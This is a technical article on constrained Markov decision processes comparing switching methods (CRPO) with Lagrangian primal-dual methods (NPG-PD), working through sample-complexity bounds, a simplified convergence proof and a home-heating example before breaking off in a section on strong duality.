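# Primal-only versus primal-dual methods for constrained Markov decision processes: how many samples each needs

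## Constrained Markov decision processes and what a sample bound counts

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker acts, earns a reward and incurs a cost. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible over time while keeping the expected total cost under a limit. Typical uses include wireless sensor networks with a cap on average power and robots that must keep the risk of damage low. Often nobody knows beforehand how the environment will respond to each action, so a learning algorithm has to find out by trial, which takes time and money.

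Two families of algorithms solve constrained Markov decision processes. Primal-only methods, also called switching methods, alternate between steps that raise reward and steps that reduce cost. Primal-dual methods, also called Lagrangian methods, add a weighted penalty for cost to the objective and keep adjusting the weight. Theorists compare the two by how many samples each needs to return a good policy. The comparison is easy to get wrong because papers define a sample differently, and some require a utility to stay above a threshold instead of a cost to stay below one.

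### The model

Suppose a controller in an electrically heated house reads the indoor and outdoor temperatures every ten minutes. This pair of readings is the *state*. The controller then sets the heater to off, low or high, which is the *action*. The next readings depend on the current state, the action and chance (a gust, an open door), but not on anything earlier, which is called the Markov property. Each step gives a reward r(s,a) for comfort and a cost c(s,a) for electricity, both between 0 and 1. A *policy* π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s.

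A discount factor γ, a little below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The *reward value* of a policy is the expected discounted sum

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where a fixed distribution ρ supplies the starting state s₀. The weights add up to H = 1/(1−γ), the *horizon*, so every value lies between 0 and H. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps. The *cost value* V_i(π) is the same sum with the i-th cost in place of the reward. Given m costs and limits d₁, …, d_m, the CMDP is the problem

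maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_i(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m.

*CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2021) uses this form. Proofs also need values for single states and actions. The *action value* Q_r^π(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and V_r^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from following π starting in s. The *advantage* Adv_r^π(s,a) = Q_r^π(s,a) − V_r^π(s) is how much better it is to take a in s than to follow π there.

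Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) recall in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that, without a cost limit, a single policy is best from every starting state and need not randomise. With a limit, the best policy may need to randomise. In a version of the heating problem with one state and two settings, high earns reward 1 and costs 1 per step, while low earns 0.4 and costs nothing. With γ = 0.9, so H = 10, and a limit of d = 4, always choosing high exceeds the limit with a cost value of 10, and always choosing low has a reward value of only 4. The best policy chooses high with probability 0.4, which gives a cost value of exactly 4 and a reward value of 10 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 6.4.

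*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one, so little randomising is needed. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, point out that the optimal policy of a CMDP need not be optimal from each later step onward, so a standard argument for unconstrained problems does not apply.

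### Why the problem is linear, and in what

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

ν_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1−γ makes the entries add up to 1, so ν_π(s,a) is a share of discounted time. Every value is then a weighted sum:

V_r(π) = H Σ_{s,a} ν_π(s,a) r(s,a),

and likewise for each cost. The tables ν that some policy can produce are exactly the non-negative ones that balance in every state s′:

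Σ_a ν(s′,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) ν(s,a),

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The left side is the time spent in s′. The right side is the part due to starting there plus the part due to arriving from elsewhere. The objective, the limits and the balance equations are all linear in ν, so the CMDP is a linear program with one unknown per state-action pair. Its solution gives back a policy: π(a|s) is ν(s,a) divided by the total for state s.

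A standard solver is enough to solve a constrained Markov decision process when the transition probabilities are known and the number of states is modest. In learning problems, the probabilities are often unknown and the states too numerous. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, 2023) prefer to search over policies directly, partly because a policy with few parameters can cover a very large state space and partly because simulated runs of the policy provide the estimates required for the search.

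The linear formulation still matters for such searches because the average of several tables that satisfy the balance equations also satisfies them, and so belongs to a real policy. An algorithm that has produced T policies can achieve this average by picking one of them uniformly at random at the start and following it to the end. This is the *mixture policy*. Its reward and cost values are the averages of its members' values, though individual members may violate the cost limit. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) returns a mixture policy. Ding and colleagues use the averaging property in a proof to turn a statement about the average of many iterates into a statement about one policy.

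Averaging two policies' action probabilities state by state usually gives a different result from averaging their occupancy measures. Suppose a prize lies behind two gates in a row, without discounting. One policy opens both gates and another opens neither. Picking one of them at random at the start, with equal probability, wins the prize half the time. Opening each gate with probability ½, the state-by-state average, wins it a quarter of the time. The policy recovered from the averaged occupancy measure opens the first gate with probability ½ and always opens the second, because only the policy that opens gates ever reaches the second gate. It also wins half the time.

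The gates also show why the problem is not convex in the policy itself. If x and y are the probabilities of opening each gate, the value is x·y. At the midpoint of (0,0) and (1,1) the value is ¼, below the average of the two ends, so the objective is not concave. If there is a cost behind the second gate with a limit of ¼, the policies (1, ¼) and (¼, 1) both meet the limit, but their midpoint (⅝, ⅝) has a cost of about 0.39, so the feasible set is not convex either. Agarwal and colleagues used a small example to prove that the objective can fail to be concave, and Ding and colleagues did the same for the objective and the feasible set together. Textbook guarantees for convex optimisation therefore do not apply to a search over policy parameters, and any proof of convergence to the best policy needs a different argument.

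### Softmax tables and the natural policy gradient

The simplest parametrisation is the *softmax table*. It keeps one number θ(s,a) per state-action pair and sets

π_θ(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_{a′} exp θ(s,a′).

Any policy that gives every action some probability fits this form, and deterministic policies are limits as the numbers run off to infinity.

Ordinary gradient ascent changes θ(s,a) in proportion to H ν_π(s) π(a|s) Adv_r^π(s,a), where ν_π(s) is the share of discounted time in state s. Entries for rarely visited states or rarely tried actions hardly move, however good the action is. The *natural policy gradient* (NPG) corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to each parameter. For a softmax table the two small factors cancel, and Agarwal and colleagues show that the step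 becomes

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( α H Adv_t(s,a) ) / Z_t(s),

with step size α and a normaliser Z_t(s) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Online-learning theorists know this as the multiplicative weights update.

The action value Q can replace the advantage in the exponent because the two differ by V_t(s), which is the same for every action and cancels in the normalisation. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the Q form for undiscounted problems and notes that the update does not depend on the starting distribution. Suppose a policy picks high and low heat with probability ½ each, their action values are 6 and 5, and αH = 1. The odds of high heat move from 1:1 to e:1, so its probability rises to about 73%. A step that reduces cost uses the negative of the cost's action values in the exponent.

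What ties these local changes to the total value is the *performance difference lemma*, due to Kakade and Langford. For any two policies π and π′,

V_r(π) − V_r(π′) = H · E[ Adv_r^{π′}(s,a) ], with s drawn from ν_π and a from π(·|s).

In words, the gain from replacing π′ with π is H times the average advantage of π's actions, where advantages are measured with the values of π′ and averaged over the states that π visits. In the one-state heating problem, the action values under "always low" are 4 for low and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for high, so high has an advantage of 0.6. The policy that picks high with probability 0.4 has an average advantage of 0.24. Multiplying by H = 10 gives 2.4, which is the gain from 4 to 6.4. The same identity holds for every cost.

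Combined with the NPG step, the lemma gives a convergence proof that never needs concavity. The update makes Adv_t(s,a) equal to 1/(αH) times log(π_{t+1}(a|s)/π_t(a|s)) + log Z_t(s). Putting this into the lemma, with the optimal policy π⋆ as the new policy, gives

V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) = (1/α) · E[ KL(π⋆‖π_t) − KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) + log Z_t(s) ], with s drawn from ν_{π⋆},

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Over many iterations the KL terms cancel in pairs and leave at most the logarithm of the number of actions, if the first policy is uniform. The gains in value from one update to the next bound the log Z terms. For unconstrained problems Agarwal and colleagues conclude that 2H²/ε updates bring the reward within ε of the best, whatever the number of states. A constrained algorithm has to run this argument on two or more signals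 at once, and the two families differ in how they do that.

### Two ways to respect the limit

Switching methods are called "primal-only" because they update only the policy, which optimisation theorists call the primal variable. At each iteration, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost values. If every estimate is within its limit plus a small tolerance τ, the algorithm takes one policy step to raise reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to lower a cost that exceeds this threshold. The main example is CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization). Xu and colleagues allow any standard policy-improvement step in CRPO and analyse the version with NPG.

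Lagrangian methods add a second variable, the multiplier λ ≥ 0, which sets the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, then raises λ if the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, never below zero, if the cost is under the limit. These methods are called primal-dual because the multiplier is the dual variable. The main example is the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) of Ding and colleagues. Vaswani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also use a multiplier, but they estimate the transition probabilities from samples and adjust the multiplier inside the estimated model, where extra updates take computing time but no new data.

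### What a finite-sample bound asserts

Fix a class of problems with S states, A actions, horizon H and margin ξ, where ξ is the room that at least one policy leaves below the limits (the Slater condition). A finite-sample upper bound is a formula n(S, A, H, ξ, ε, p) with a guarantee attached. On every problem in the class, an algorithm that has drawn n samples returns a policy π̂ such that, with probability at least 1−p,

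V_r(π̂) ≥ V_r(π⋆) − ε and V_i(π̂) ≤ d_i + ε for every i.

This version, which allows constraint violations of up to ε, is called *relaxed feasibility*. *Strict feasibility* requires V_i(π̂) ≤ d_i. In either case, the guarantee may fail with probability at most p because of unrepresentative samples.

The guarantee covers every problem in the class, so it describes the worst one, and an easy problem may need far fewer samples. A lower bound means that, for any algorithm, some problem in the class requires at least a certain number of samples. Theorists call an algorithm near-optimal when its guarantee matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. Those constants can be large. The estimation lemma of Vaswani and colleagues, for example, has a factor of 72 in front of its logarithm, so the formulas are more useful for seeing how the need for data grows than for estimating how much a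 given project needs.

Some guarantees instead concern averages, such as Ding and colleagues' bounds on the expected optimality gap and expected violation of their sample-based algorithms. An expected violation of at most ε still allows up to a one-in-ten chance of a violation of 10ε or more, so such a bound does not directly give one that holds with 99% probability.

### Updates, trajectories, transitions and queries

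In these papers, T usually stands for the number of policy updates, not the number of samples. The 2H²/ε figure for NPG assumes exact values and involves no samples. The algorithm needs samples when it has to estimate the values used in each update.

Ding and colleagues count *trajectories*, meaning complete runs of a policy. To keep runs finite, they stop each one with probability 1−γ at every step. A run therefore reaches the reward t steps ahead with probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards over a run equals V_r. The average run length is H.

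Xu and colleagues count single transitions. Their critic, which estimates action values, uses temporal-difference learning. After each step from one state to the next, it nudges its estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows. Their analysis draws each starting state from the policy's long-run distribution and does not count the steps it may take to reach that state.

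Suppose an algorithm makes T = 1,000 updates with K = 200 trajectories each, and γ = 0.99, so H = 100. It consumes

T × K × H = 1,000 × 200 × 100 = 20 million transitions.

For NPG-PD even this is too low if K is the number of advantage estimates, as it is in the sample-based algorithm. One estimate takes a run to select a state and action, a run from there to estimate the action value, and another from the same state to estimate the state's value, about 3H transitions altogether. With one more run per update to measure the constraint, the total is 1,000 × 601 × 100, or about 60 million. Had K been the number of temporal-difference steps, as in CRPO, it would have been 200,000. The same product TK can thus stand for amounts of data that differ by a factor of 300. (This compares units and not algorithms: 200 single transitions carry much less information than 200 full runs.)

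A fourth unit is the query to a *generative model*, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state. Vaswani and colleagues draw N next states for each state-action pair, so their total is N × S × A queries. Each query yields one transition, but the learner can choose the state it starts from. A simulator of the house can show the effect of setting the heater to low at −20 °C at any time, while a controller in a real house has to wait for such a night. The advantage estimates in NPG-PD need an environment that can restart twice from the same state, which is less than a generative model provides but more than a real house allows.

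Two bounds can therefore have the same formula but require very different numbers of transitions. For relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove that S·A·H³/ε² samples suffice, up to constants and logarithms, and Liu and colleagues prove the same bound. Vaswani and colleagues count queries, each of which returns one transition, while Liu and colleagues count episodes of exactly H steps. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 100 and ε = 10, the formula gives one million, which is a million transitions if it counts queries and a hundred million if it counts episodes. The extra factor of H doesn't mean the algorithm is wasteful, because Liu and colleagues study a harder problem. They let the transition probabilities change from step to step within an episode, so the learner has H times as many to estimate, and it cannot jump to a state of its choice.

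### One notation

Ding and colleagues, like Vaswani and colleagues, replace the cost by a *utility* g, also between 0 and 1, whose value must be at least a threshold b. Setting c = 1 − g gives V_c = H − V_g, so V_g ≥ b is the same constraint as V_c ≤ H − b. With H = 100, a utility value of at least 70 is a cost value of at most 30. A higher b therefore makes the constraint stricter. Liu and colleagues also write b, but for an upper limit on cost, so a higher b makes their constraint looser.

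| Symbol | Meaning | Differences between papers |
|---|---|---|
| V_r, V_i, d_i | Reward value, cost values and their limits | Xu and colleagues write J₀ and J_i for the values |
| H | 1/(1−γ), the effective number of steps that count | For Liu and colleagues, the fixed length of an episode |
| ξ | Margin by which some policy stays below every limit | ζ in Vaswani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues use ξ for the starting distribution |
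| τ | Overshoot that a switching method accepts before it takes a cost step | η in Xu and colleagues |
| δ | Amount by which training lowers the limit, to be safe | Δ in Vaswani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who use δ for the failure probability p |
| ε | Largest optimality gap accepted and, under relaxed feasibility, largest violation | Same meaning, but check the scale of the values |

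The scale matters because some authors multiply every value by 1−γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. An error of ε on that scale is an error of εH on the ordinary one, and a margin of ξ likewise becomes ξH. A bound proportional to 1/(ε²ξ²) therefore gains a factor of H⁴ when converted to the ordinary scale. Vaswani and colleagues convert an earlier zero-violation bound by Bai and co-workers this way, which raises its dependence on the horizon from H² to H⁶.

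## The case for switching between reward and cost steps

When Xu and colleagues designed CRPO, most algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes used a multiplier. They objected that such algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size, and so need a lot of tuning. Primal-only algorithms avoided this problem, but none had been proved to converge to the best feasible policy. CRPO has no multiplier, and Xu and colleagues prove that it comes within any chosen distance of the best feasible policy after a finite number of updates.

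### The algorithm

CRPO needs a step size α, a tolerance τ, a number of updates T and a starting policy π₀. It also keeps a set N₀ of policies that have passed its test, which is empty at first. For t = 0, 1, …, T−1 it does the following:

1. Estimate the action values of π_t for the reward and for every cost.
2. Compute each cost value as V_i(π_t) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s) π_t(a|s) Q_i(s,a), using the estimates from step 1.
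3. If V_i(π_t) ≤ d_i + τ for every i, add π_t to N₀ and take one step to raise reward: multiply each π_t(a|s) by exp(αH Q_r(s,a)) and normalise.
4. Otherwise, choose any cost i above its threshold and take one step to lower it: multiply each π_t(a|s) by exp(−αH Q_i(s,a)) and normalise.

After the last update, CRPO returns a member of N₀ chosen uniformly at random, which amounts to returning the mixture policy of N₀. Step 2 requires no new data because its sum uses only the starting distribution, the current policy and estimates the algorithm already has.

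In the one-state heating problem, a policy is a single number p, the probability of high heat. With γ = 0.9, the policy's cost value is 10p and its reward value is 4 + 6p. The cost limit is 4. This test case uses αH = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, and starts at p = ½. A reward step multiplies the odds of high heat by exp(0.06), because high heat earns 0.6 more than low heat. A cost step multiplies them by exp(−0.1), because high heat costs 1 more.

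The starting policy has a cost value of 5, above the threshold of 4.5, so CRPO takes three cost steps, which lower the cost value to 4.26. It then repeats a cycle of eight updates, five of them reward steps and three cost steps, while the cost value moves between 4.26 and 4.60. The members of N₀ in this cycle have an average cost value of 4.35 and an average reward value of 6.61. This average reward is higher than the best feasible policy's 6.4 only because the average cost exceeds the limit of 4 by 0.35.

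In this example, CRPO takes three cost steps for every five reward steps, a ratio of 0.6. A Lagrangian method would settle on a multiplier of the same value, because a penalty of 0.6 per unit of cost reduces the net reward of high heat to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, equal to that of low heat. CRPO reaches this ratio without computing a multiplier.

The rule comes from convex optimisation. Lan and Zhou's *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (2016) proposed a version of it called cooperative stochastic approximation. CRPO's proof keeps that paper's counting argument but uses the performance difference lemma in place of convexity.

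### What a method without a multiplier saves

A Lagrangian method needs a starting value and a step size for the multiplier, and some methods also cap the multiplier. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* that the cap in earlier methods, including NPG-PD, depends on the margin ξ, so the user has to know the margin beforehand. Besides the policy's step size, CRPO needs only a tolerance. Xu and colleagues found almost the same learning curves for tolerances from 0.5 to 10 in their experiments on a simulated two-link pendulum. The choice of tolerance still matters, because the returned policy may violate the constraint by that amount.

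Xu and colleagues stress most that CRPO reacts quickly. Suppose the heating controller has learned to choose low heat almost always, so its cost value is close to 0, but the multiplier is still at 2 after an earlier period of overspending. With a multiplier step size of 0.01, each update lowers the multiplier by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. High heat stays less attractive than low heat until the multiplier falls below 0.6, which takes 35 updates. Throughout those updates, the policy keeps moving away from high heat although its cost is already far below the limit. CRPO takes a reward step at the first of them. A larger step size shortens the delay, but Xu and colleagues warn that it also makes the algorithm too cautious, with low reward.

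Reacting immediately has a drawback that they do not discuss, because a cost step ignores reward. In a house with many states, it reduces heating wherever heating uses electricity, including on the coldest nights, when comfort is worth the most. Later reward steps have to restore the heating on those nights. A Lagrangian step weighs reward against cost in every state at once, so when its multiplier is about right, it makes fewer changes that have to be reversed. Reacting quickly therefore helps mainly while the multiplier is far from its proper value.

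CRPO also doesn't need a feasible starting policy, but neither does NPG-PD. Interior-point methods do need one, because the logarithmic penalty they add to the objective is undefined once a cost exceeds its limit.

Finally, CRPO is easy to add to existing software, because each update is an ordinary policy-improvement step. Xu and colleagues say this step can use NPG or other optimisers, such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They expect their convergence results to carry over to TRPO, which they regard as NPG with an adaptive step size.

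CRPO's guarantee covers only the policy it returns at the end, so it does not make training safe. The algorithm has to run each policy to estimate its values, including policies that fail the test. In the heating example, three of every eight updates evaluate a policy that exceeds the limit by more than the tolerance.

### A convergence proof with exact values

The following derivation simplifies the argument published by Xu and colleagues, who do not state this result. It assumes that the algorithm knows all values exactly and replaces one of their lemmas with a sharper bound. The policy starts out uniform.

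Let π⋆ be the best feasible policy, and define

Φ_t = E[ KL(π⋆‖π_t) ], with s drawn from ν_{π⋆}.

This is the distance from the best feasible policy to the current one, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. It is never negative, and Φ₀ is at most log A if the initial policy is uniform.

**One update.** For a reward step, the earlier identity for the optimality gap under NPG becomes

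V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) = (Φ_t − Φ_{t+1})/α + (1/α) E[ log Z_t(s) ],

where Z_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(αH Adv_t(s,a)) is the normaliser. To bound log Z_t, the proof uses Hoeffding's lemma: if a random quantity X has mean zero and lies in an interval of width w, then log E[exp X] ≤ w²/8. Here X is αH Adv_t(s,a), with the action drawn from π_t. Its mean is zero, because a policy has no average advantage over itself. Action values lie between 0 and H, so X lies in an interval of width αH². Therefore log Z_t(s) ≤ α²H⁴/8 in every state, and

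V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) ≤ (Φ_t − Φ_{t+1})/α + αH⁴/8.

A step that lowers cost i has the opposite sign in the exponent, and the same reasoning gives

V_i(π_t) − V_i(π⋆) ≤ (Φ_t − Φ_{t+1})/α + αH⁴/8.

These two inequalities explain why reward steps and cost steps do not undo each other's progress. The same distance Φ to the same policy π⋆ measures progress for both. A step moves the policy closer to π⋆ whenever π_t is worse than π⋆ by more than αH⁴/8 on the signal, reward or cost, that the step improves.

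**All updates.** Suppose CRPO takes a cost step at time t. Then V_i(π_t) > d_i + τ for the cost it chose. Since π⋆ is feasible, V_i(π⋆) ≤ d_i, so the left side of the second inequality is larger than τ. Let n be the number of policies in N₀. Adding up all T inequalities makes the Φ terms cancel in pairs and leaves

Σ_{t in N₀} [ V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) ] + τ(T − n) ≤ (log A)/α + TαH⁴/8.

Now choose

α = √(8 log A / T) / H² and τ = H² √(2 log A / T).

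Each of the two terms on the right then equals τT/4, so the right side is τT/2.

**Counting.** If N₀ were empty, the left side would be at least τT, which is more than τT/2. So at least one policy passes the test. Moving τ(T − n) to the right and dividing by n gives

average of V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) over N₀ ≤ τ (1 − T/(2n)).

If fewer than half of the policies passed, the right side is negative, so the average reward of those that passed exceeds the optimum. If at least half passed, the right side is at most τ/2. In both cases the mixture policy has an optimality gap of at most τ. Its violation is also at most τ, because N₀ contains only policies whose violation is at most τ. Xu and colleagues, and Lan and Zhou, prove lemmas with the same two cases.

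To reach accuracy ε, set τ = ε, which requires

T = 2H⁴ log A / ε²

updates. With A = 5, H = 100 and ε = 10, a tenth of the largest possible value, this is about 3.2 million. In the one-state heating problem, the formula asks for about 55,000 updates for a tolerance of 0.5, although the run above settled into its cycle after three. Like any worst-case bound, it says little about an easy problem.

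This τ is slightly larger than necessary, since the gap is at most τ/2. With half the tolerance, τ = H²√(log A / (2T)), the right side of the summed inequality is τT. N₀ is still never empty, because every cost step exceeds the threshold strictly, and the gap and the violation are again both at most τ. This reduces T to H⁴ log A / (2ε²), or about 800,000 in the example. The same argument would give exactly this T if there were no constraint and every step were a reward step, so by this count the constraint requires no extra updates.

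The starting policy enters the formulas only through Φ₀, which replaces log A when the start is not uniform. With five actions, a uniform start has Φ₀ ≈ 1.6. A start that gives the best action a probability of one in a million in every state has Φ₀ ≈ 13.8 and needs between eight and nine times as many updates. An infeasible start therefore does not in itself increase the number of updates, but a start that gives the best actions very little probability does.

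### Why the rate is 1/√T

Agarwal and colleagues prove a much smaller bound of 2H²/ε updates for unconstrained problems. With H = 100 and ε = 10, that is 2,000 updates instead of millions. Their proof works because the gains in value that bound the log Z terms add up to the total improvement, which cannot exceed H.

Under switching, this sum no longer works because the gains on the reward steps alone can add up to far more than H. A reward step may raise the reward value by 0.1, the next cost step may lower it by 0.1, and the reward step after that may raise it by 0.1 again. The proof above therefore bounds each log Z_t separately, which leaves an error of αH⁴/8 per update. A small α keeps this error small but slows progress towards π⋆, and the best choice of α gives a rate of 1/√T.

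Lan and Zhou note that 1/√T is the best possible rate for general convex problems with constraints. This doesn't rule out a faster rate for CMDPs, which have more structure because they are linear programs in the occupancy measure. Liu, Zhou and colleagues reach log(T)/T with exact values, but their method uses a multiplier. The published guarantee for CRPO is still 1/√T.

### What the proof does not assume

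The proof uses the constraint only once, in the inequality V_i(π⋆) ≤ d_i, and does not use the Slater condition. If π⋆ were replaced by any other feasible policy, the same argument would show that CRPO does at least as well as that policy, up to τ.

If the limit in the heating problem is 0, the only feasible policy is to always choose low heat, and the margin ξ is 0. The bound for CRPO stays the same. But Ding and colleagues assume the Slater condition throughout their analysis of NPG-PD. They use it to prove that the best multiplier is at most the largest possible loss of reward divided by ξ, which gives no bound when ξ is 0. They call the condition mild because users usually know some policy that keeps well within the limit. This is often true, so the difference matters mainly when the limit is close to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve.

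Some algorithms that do not switch also converge to the best solution without a Slater-type assumption. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) gives such algorithms for problems that become convex after a change of variables, as a CMDP does when one passes from policies to occupancy measures. All these guarantees allow a small violation. To find a policy that never exceeds the limit, CRPO would have to train with a lower limit, which works only if some policy has a cost below the original one.

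The proof also implies that if N₀ is empty after T updates with exact values and the prescribed α and τ, no policy meets the limits. The limits then have to change, because more training would not help.

### Several constraints

With several costs, a step that reduces one may increase another. Suppose the house has one limit on electricity use and another on the time spent below 18 °C. A step that cuts electricity use makes the house colder, and the next step has to heat it again. A possible concern is that the algorithm alternates between the two limits forever.

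The distance Φ rules this out. The policy π⋆ meets both limits, so a step on either cost moves the current policy closer to it as long as that cost is above its threshold. A step on any such cost contributes more than τ to the summed inequality. The proof therefore holds whichever of these costs the algorithm chooses, and the number of costs m does not appear in the bound. A policy enters N₀ only if it passes every test, so the returned policy exceeds no limit by more than τ. Each update needs m + 1 value tables instead of two, but one set of transitions can train them all, since the tables differ only in which cost the algorithm takes from each transition.

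Xu and colleagues present CRPO's handling of several constraints as an advance over cooperative stochastic approximation, which allows only one. For convex problems, though, *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints* (Basu and Nandy, 2019) had already extended that method to several constraints and proved a rate of 1/√N after N steps. CRPO's new contribution is to extend the method to policies, where neither the objective nor the feasible set is convex. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) allows several rewards as well as several costs. Its guarantee also applies to tabular softmax policies, but requires the method's adaptive weights to stay within fixed bounds.

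### Which policy to return

CRPO returns a random member of N₀ because the proof bounds only the average reward over N₀, and some members may have a much lower reward than others. The cost guarantee is stronger, since with exact values every member exceeds each limit by at most τ.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, criticise CRPO for oscillating near the limit without keeping track of the best policy it has found. Their variant stores the best policy that passed the constraint check. With exact values, this change cannot lower the reward, because the best policy in N₀ is at least as good as the average one. It also gives a single policy instead of a mixture. With estimated values it is riskier, because the policy with the highest estimate may rank first only because of estimation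 error.

Lan and Zhou report that Polyak's subgradient method already chose the best passing candidate. *Solving Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints Efficiently* (2021) dates that method to 1967 and describes cooperative stochastic approximation as its counterpart for noisy data. Lan and Zhou's method instead returns a weighted average of the passing points, which works because their problem is convex. Constrained MDPs are not convex in the policy, but CRPO's random choice among passing policies has the same averaging effect on their occupancy measures.

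### The published bound and its factor SA

The main theorem of Xu and colleagues for softmax tables covers estimated values. With high probability, both the optimality gap and the violation are at most a constant times

√(SA) · H^1.5 / √T.

The number of updates needed for accuracy ε grows in proportion to SA. The simplified bound replaces √(SA)·H^1.5 with H²√(log A), so it does not depend on the number of states.

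The factor SA comes from how the published proof bounds the gain from one update. Since the gains do not add up under switching, Xu and colleagues bound each one by the distance the parameters move, measured in the 2-norm (the square root of the sum of squares). An update adds αH times the whole value table to the parameters. The table has SA entries of up to H each, so its 2-norm can be as large as √(SA)·H. Hoeffding's lemma avoids the factor SA because it is applied to the actions in one state at a time, and the results are then averaged over states.

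The factor has nothing to do with switching, as a thought experiment confirms. Suppose we split every state of the house into two identical copies, for instance by recording whether the minute is odd or even. With exact values, CRPO makes the same decisions and earns the same rewards as before. But the value table has twice as many entries, so its 2-norm is √2 times larger, and the published bound gets worse although the problem has not changed.

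The horizon factor H^1.5 needs a correction. The published proof drops a factor of H when it substitutes the formula for the parameter change, using α times the value table instead of αH times the table. The same step bounds the table's 2-norm by SA·H, although √(SA)·H would be enough. Redoing the argument with exact values gives the following rates, without constants.

| Bound on one update | Gap and violation after T updates |
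|---|---|
| 2-norm, as published | √(SA) · H^1.5 / √T |
| 2-norm, with the missing H restored | √(SA) · H² / √T |
| 2-norm, with the missing H and the sharper norm bound | (SA)^¼ · H² / √T |
| Hoeffding's lemma, state by state | √(log A) · H² / √T |

So the published rate only appears to have a better dependence on the horizon. After the correction, all the versions scale with H² and differ only in how they depend on S and A.

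For S = 20, A = 5, H = 100 and ε = 10 as before, with rewards and costs of at most 1 and the constants that Xu and colleagues give, a uniform start requires about 370 million updates. The simplified bound gives 3.2 million. Part of the difference comes from constants that cover estimation error, which the simplified bound leaves out. If a finer temperature grid raises S to 2,000, the published figure grows to 37 billion, while the simplified one stays at 3.2 million.

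Ma and colleagues have the closest published result to a bound without SA, in a setting that includes uncertain transition probabilities. They avoid the 2-norm by requiring every entry of the value table to be accurate to within a fixed error. They prove a rate of 1/√T plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty, which vanishes when there is only one possible set of transition probabilities. But they assume that every policy spends at least a share p_min of its discounted time in every state. These shares add up to 1, so p_min is at most 1/S, and any constant that contains 1/p_min reintroduces a dependence on the number of states. The simplified proof does not need this assumption because it only averages over the states that π⋆ visits.

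The comparison by Liu, Zhou and colleagues lists CRPO and NPG-PD with the same 1/√T rate for exact values, but it leaves out all factors that depend on S and A. Ding and colleagues prove a rate for NPG-PD that does not depend on the number of states or actions. By the argument above, switching with exact values also needs no more updates in a large state space than in a small one, so the √(SA) in CRPO's rate does not give NPG-PD an advantage. The number of states matters once the algorithm has to estimate the values, because each update then needs enough data to fill a table with SA entries for the reward and for every cost.

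## The case for a Lagrange multiplier

Ding, Zhang and colleagues argue for a multiplier by pointing to the drawbacks of the alternatives. A primal method has to keep its policies close to the feasible region, and they note that the proof for CRPO needs a careful relaxation of the constraint. A purely dual method, which searches over multipliers alone, has to solve a full unconstrained problem for every multiplier it tries. Their primal-dual method, NPG-PD, takes one policy step and one multiplier step per iteration. In *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), they gave what they believe to be the first proof that a method of this kind reaches the best feasible policy at a known rate. An extended version appeared in a journal in 2025.

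### The Lagrangian and strong duality

With one cost, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, L(π, λ) is the value of π in an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, plus the constant λd, so any method for unconstrained problems can maximise it. The *dual function* D(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. It is at least V_r(π⋆), because the best feasible policy π⋆ meets the limit and so the penalty term cannot lower its score. *Strong duality* means that D(λ⋆) = V_r(π⋆) for some multiplier λ⋆.

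Problems that are not convex often lack this property. Constrained MDPs have it because policies can be mixed. Imagine a curve that gives, for every possible limit on cost, the best reward value that a policy can reach under that limit. If one policy is best at a limit of 2 and another at a limit of 6, choosing between them by a fair coin costs at most 4 on average and earns the average of their rewards. The curve therefore lies on or above every chord, which makes it concave, and some straight line touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. With λ⋆ as the slope of that line,

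V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π⋆) + λ⋆ (V_c(π) − d) for every policy π.

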